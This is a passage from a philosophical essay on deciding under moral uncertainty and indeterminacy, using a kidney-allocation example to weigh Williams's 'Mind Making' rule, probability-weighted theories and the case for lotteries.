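The probabilities are a problem too. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) treats a theory's probability as a stand-in for the share of people who support it. This is a reasonable way to represent a society's views, but a theory's popularity isn't the probability that it is true. A survey of verdicts doesn't measure popularity either, because people can reach "patient A" by different theories. Szabo and Modgil also discuss fanatical outcomes, in which a theory with very little support has an outsized effect. For example, if a theory with a probability of 1% gives patient A 1,000 points and patient B none, it adds 10 points to A's score, far more than B's lead of 1.6.

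In Williams's view, what you ought to do depends on your doubts about the facts, such as how long a transplant will last, but not on your doubts about what matters morally. If only years of life matter, the hospital ought to choose patient B, however unsure its staff are about ethics. This view avoids the problem of comparing moral theories, but it gives staff no rule they could knowingly follow.

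### Choosing when there is nothing to find out

Expected choiceworthiness assumes that one theory is correct and that we don't know which. If the kidney case is indeterminate, there is no hidden answer to assign probabilities to, so we need a different rule. Under Williams's rule, you may choose any option that isn't determinately wrong. The hospital may therefore choose patient A or patient B. It may not pass over A for someone who is like A but would gain only five years.

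The rule has a second part, which Williams calls Mind Making. When it is indeterminate which option is right, he thinks you have to judge that one is right and resolve to act on that judgment in future cases, whereas with an exact tie you can pick one option today and the other tomorrow. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), an earlier paper of his, describes the first choice as capricious and the later ones as constrained by it. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, he applies the theory to choices between conflicting values, and the kidney case seems to be one of these.

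The invented weights from the earlier section on indeterminacy show what this commits a hospital to. Patient A comes first if one dependent and two years of waiting together outweigh 10 years of life, and by choosing A, the hospital accepts that they do. If the next pair is the same except that the patient without the dependent would gain only nine more years than the other, the hospital must choose the patient with the dependent. If the difference were 12 years, it could still choose either patient.

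Breaking the commitment can lead to a worse overall result, whatever the weights. Suppose the hospital gives the first kidney to patient A, who has a dependent and has waited longer, over a patient who would gain ten more years of life. It then gives the second kidney to a patient who would gain nine more years, over one who has a dependent and the same advantage in waiting time. The opposite choices would also have helped one dependent and rewarded the same amount of waiting, and they would have gained an extra year of life. Williams holds that a sequence of choices like this is determinately wrong, even though each choice was permissible by itself.

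The same reasoning seems to count against a lottery over 100 identical pairs. Unless the weights make the patients exactly equal, about 47 kidneys go to the wrong patient if the weighting favors patient A, and about 53 if it favors patient B. Always choosing A is right on some weightings and wrong on others, so it is not determinately wrong, and the same is true of always choosing B. Mind Making therefore produces results as one-sided as majority rule, but without giving the majority any special claim to decide which side wins.

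Mind Making is hard on the patients who lose out. The hundredth patient B misses out because of a judgment the hospital made in the first case, which could as easily have gone the other way. Williams concedes that such choices should leave us uneasy, because we reached our verdict through an unreliable process, but he adds that an unreliable coffee machine can still make a great cup of coffee. That may reassure an individual deciding how to vote, but it offers little to 100 people who needed a kidney. The hospital would also have to tell each patient B's family that patient A was the better candidate, while knowing that no fact had made this true.

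Williams prefers Mind Making, but he also rates highly a rule that chooses the option that is right on the largest share of acceptable weightings. If all the weights in the invented ranges count equally, patient A comes first on about two thirds of them, so A would get the kidney. This rule makes the choice less arbitrary, but the result depends on where somebody set the limits of the ranges.

A better reply to the objection questions what the calculation includes. It counts years of life, dependents and waiting time, but not whether each patient had a chance. If a fair chance is valuable in itself, a hospital could include it, and a lottery would then no longer be wrong on every weighting. Williams's rule would permit the hospital to adopt a lottery, but the hospital would have to settle on it and keep using it for later pairs like these, not just when the family of the first patient B complains.
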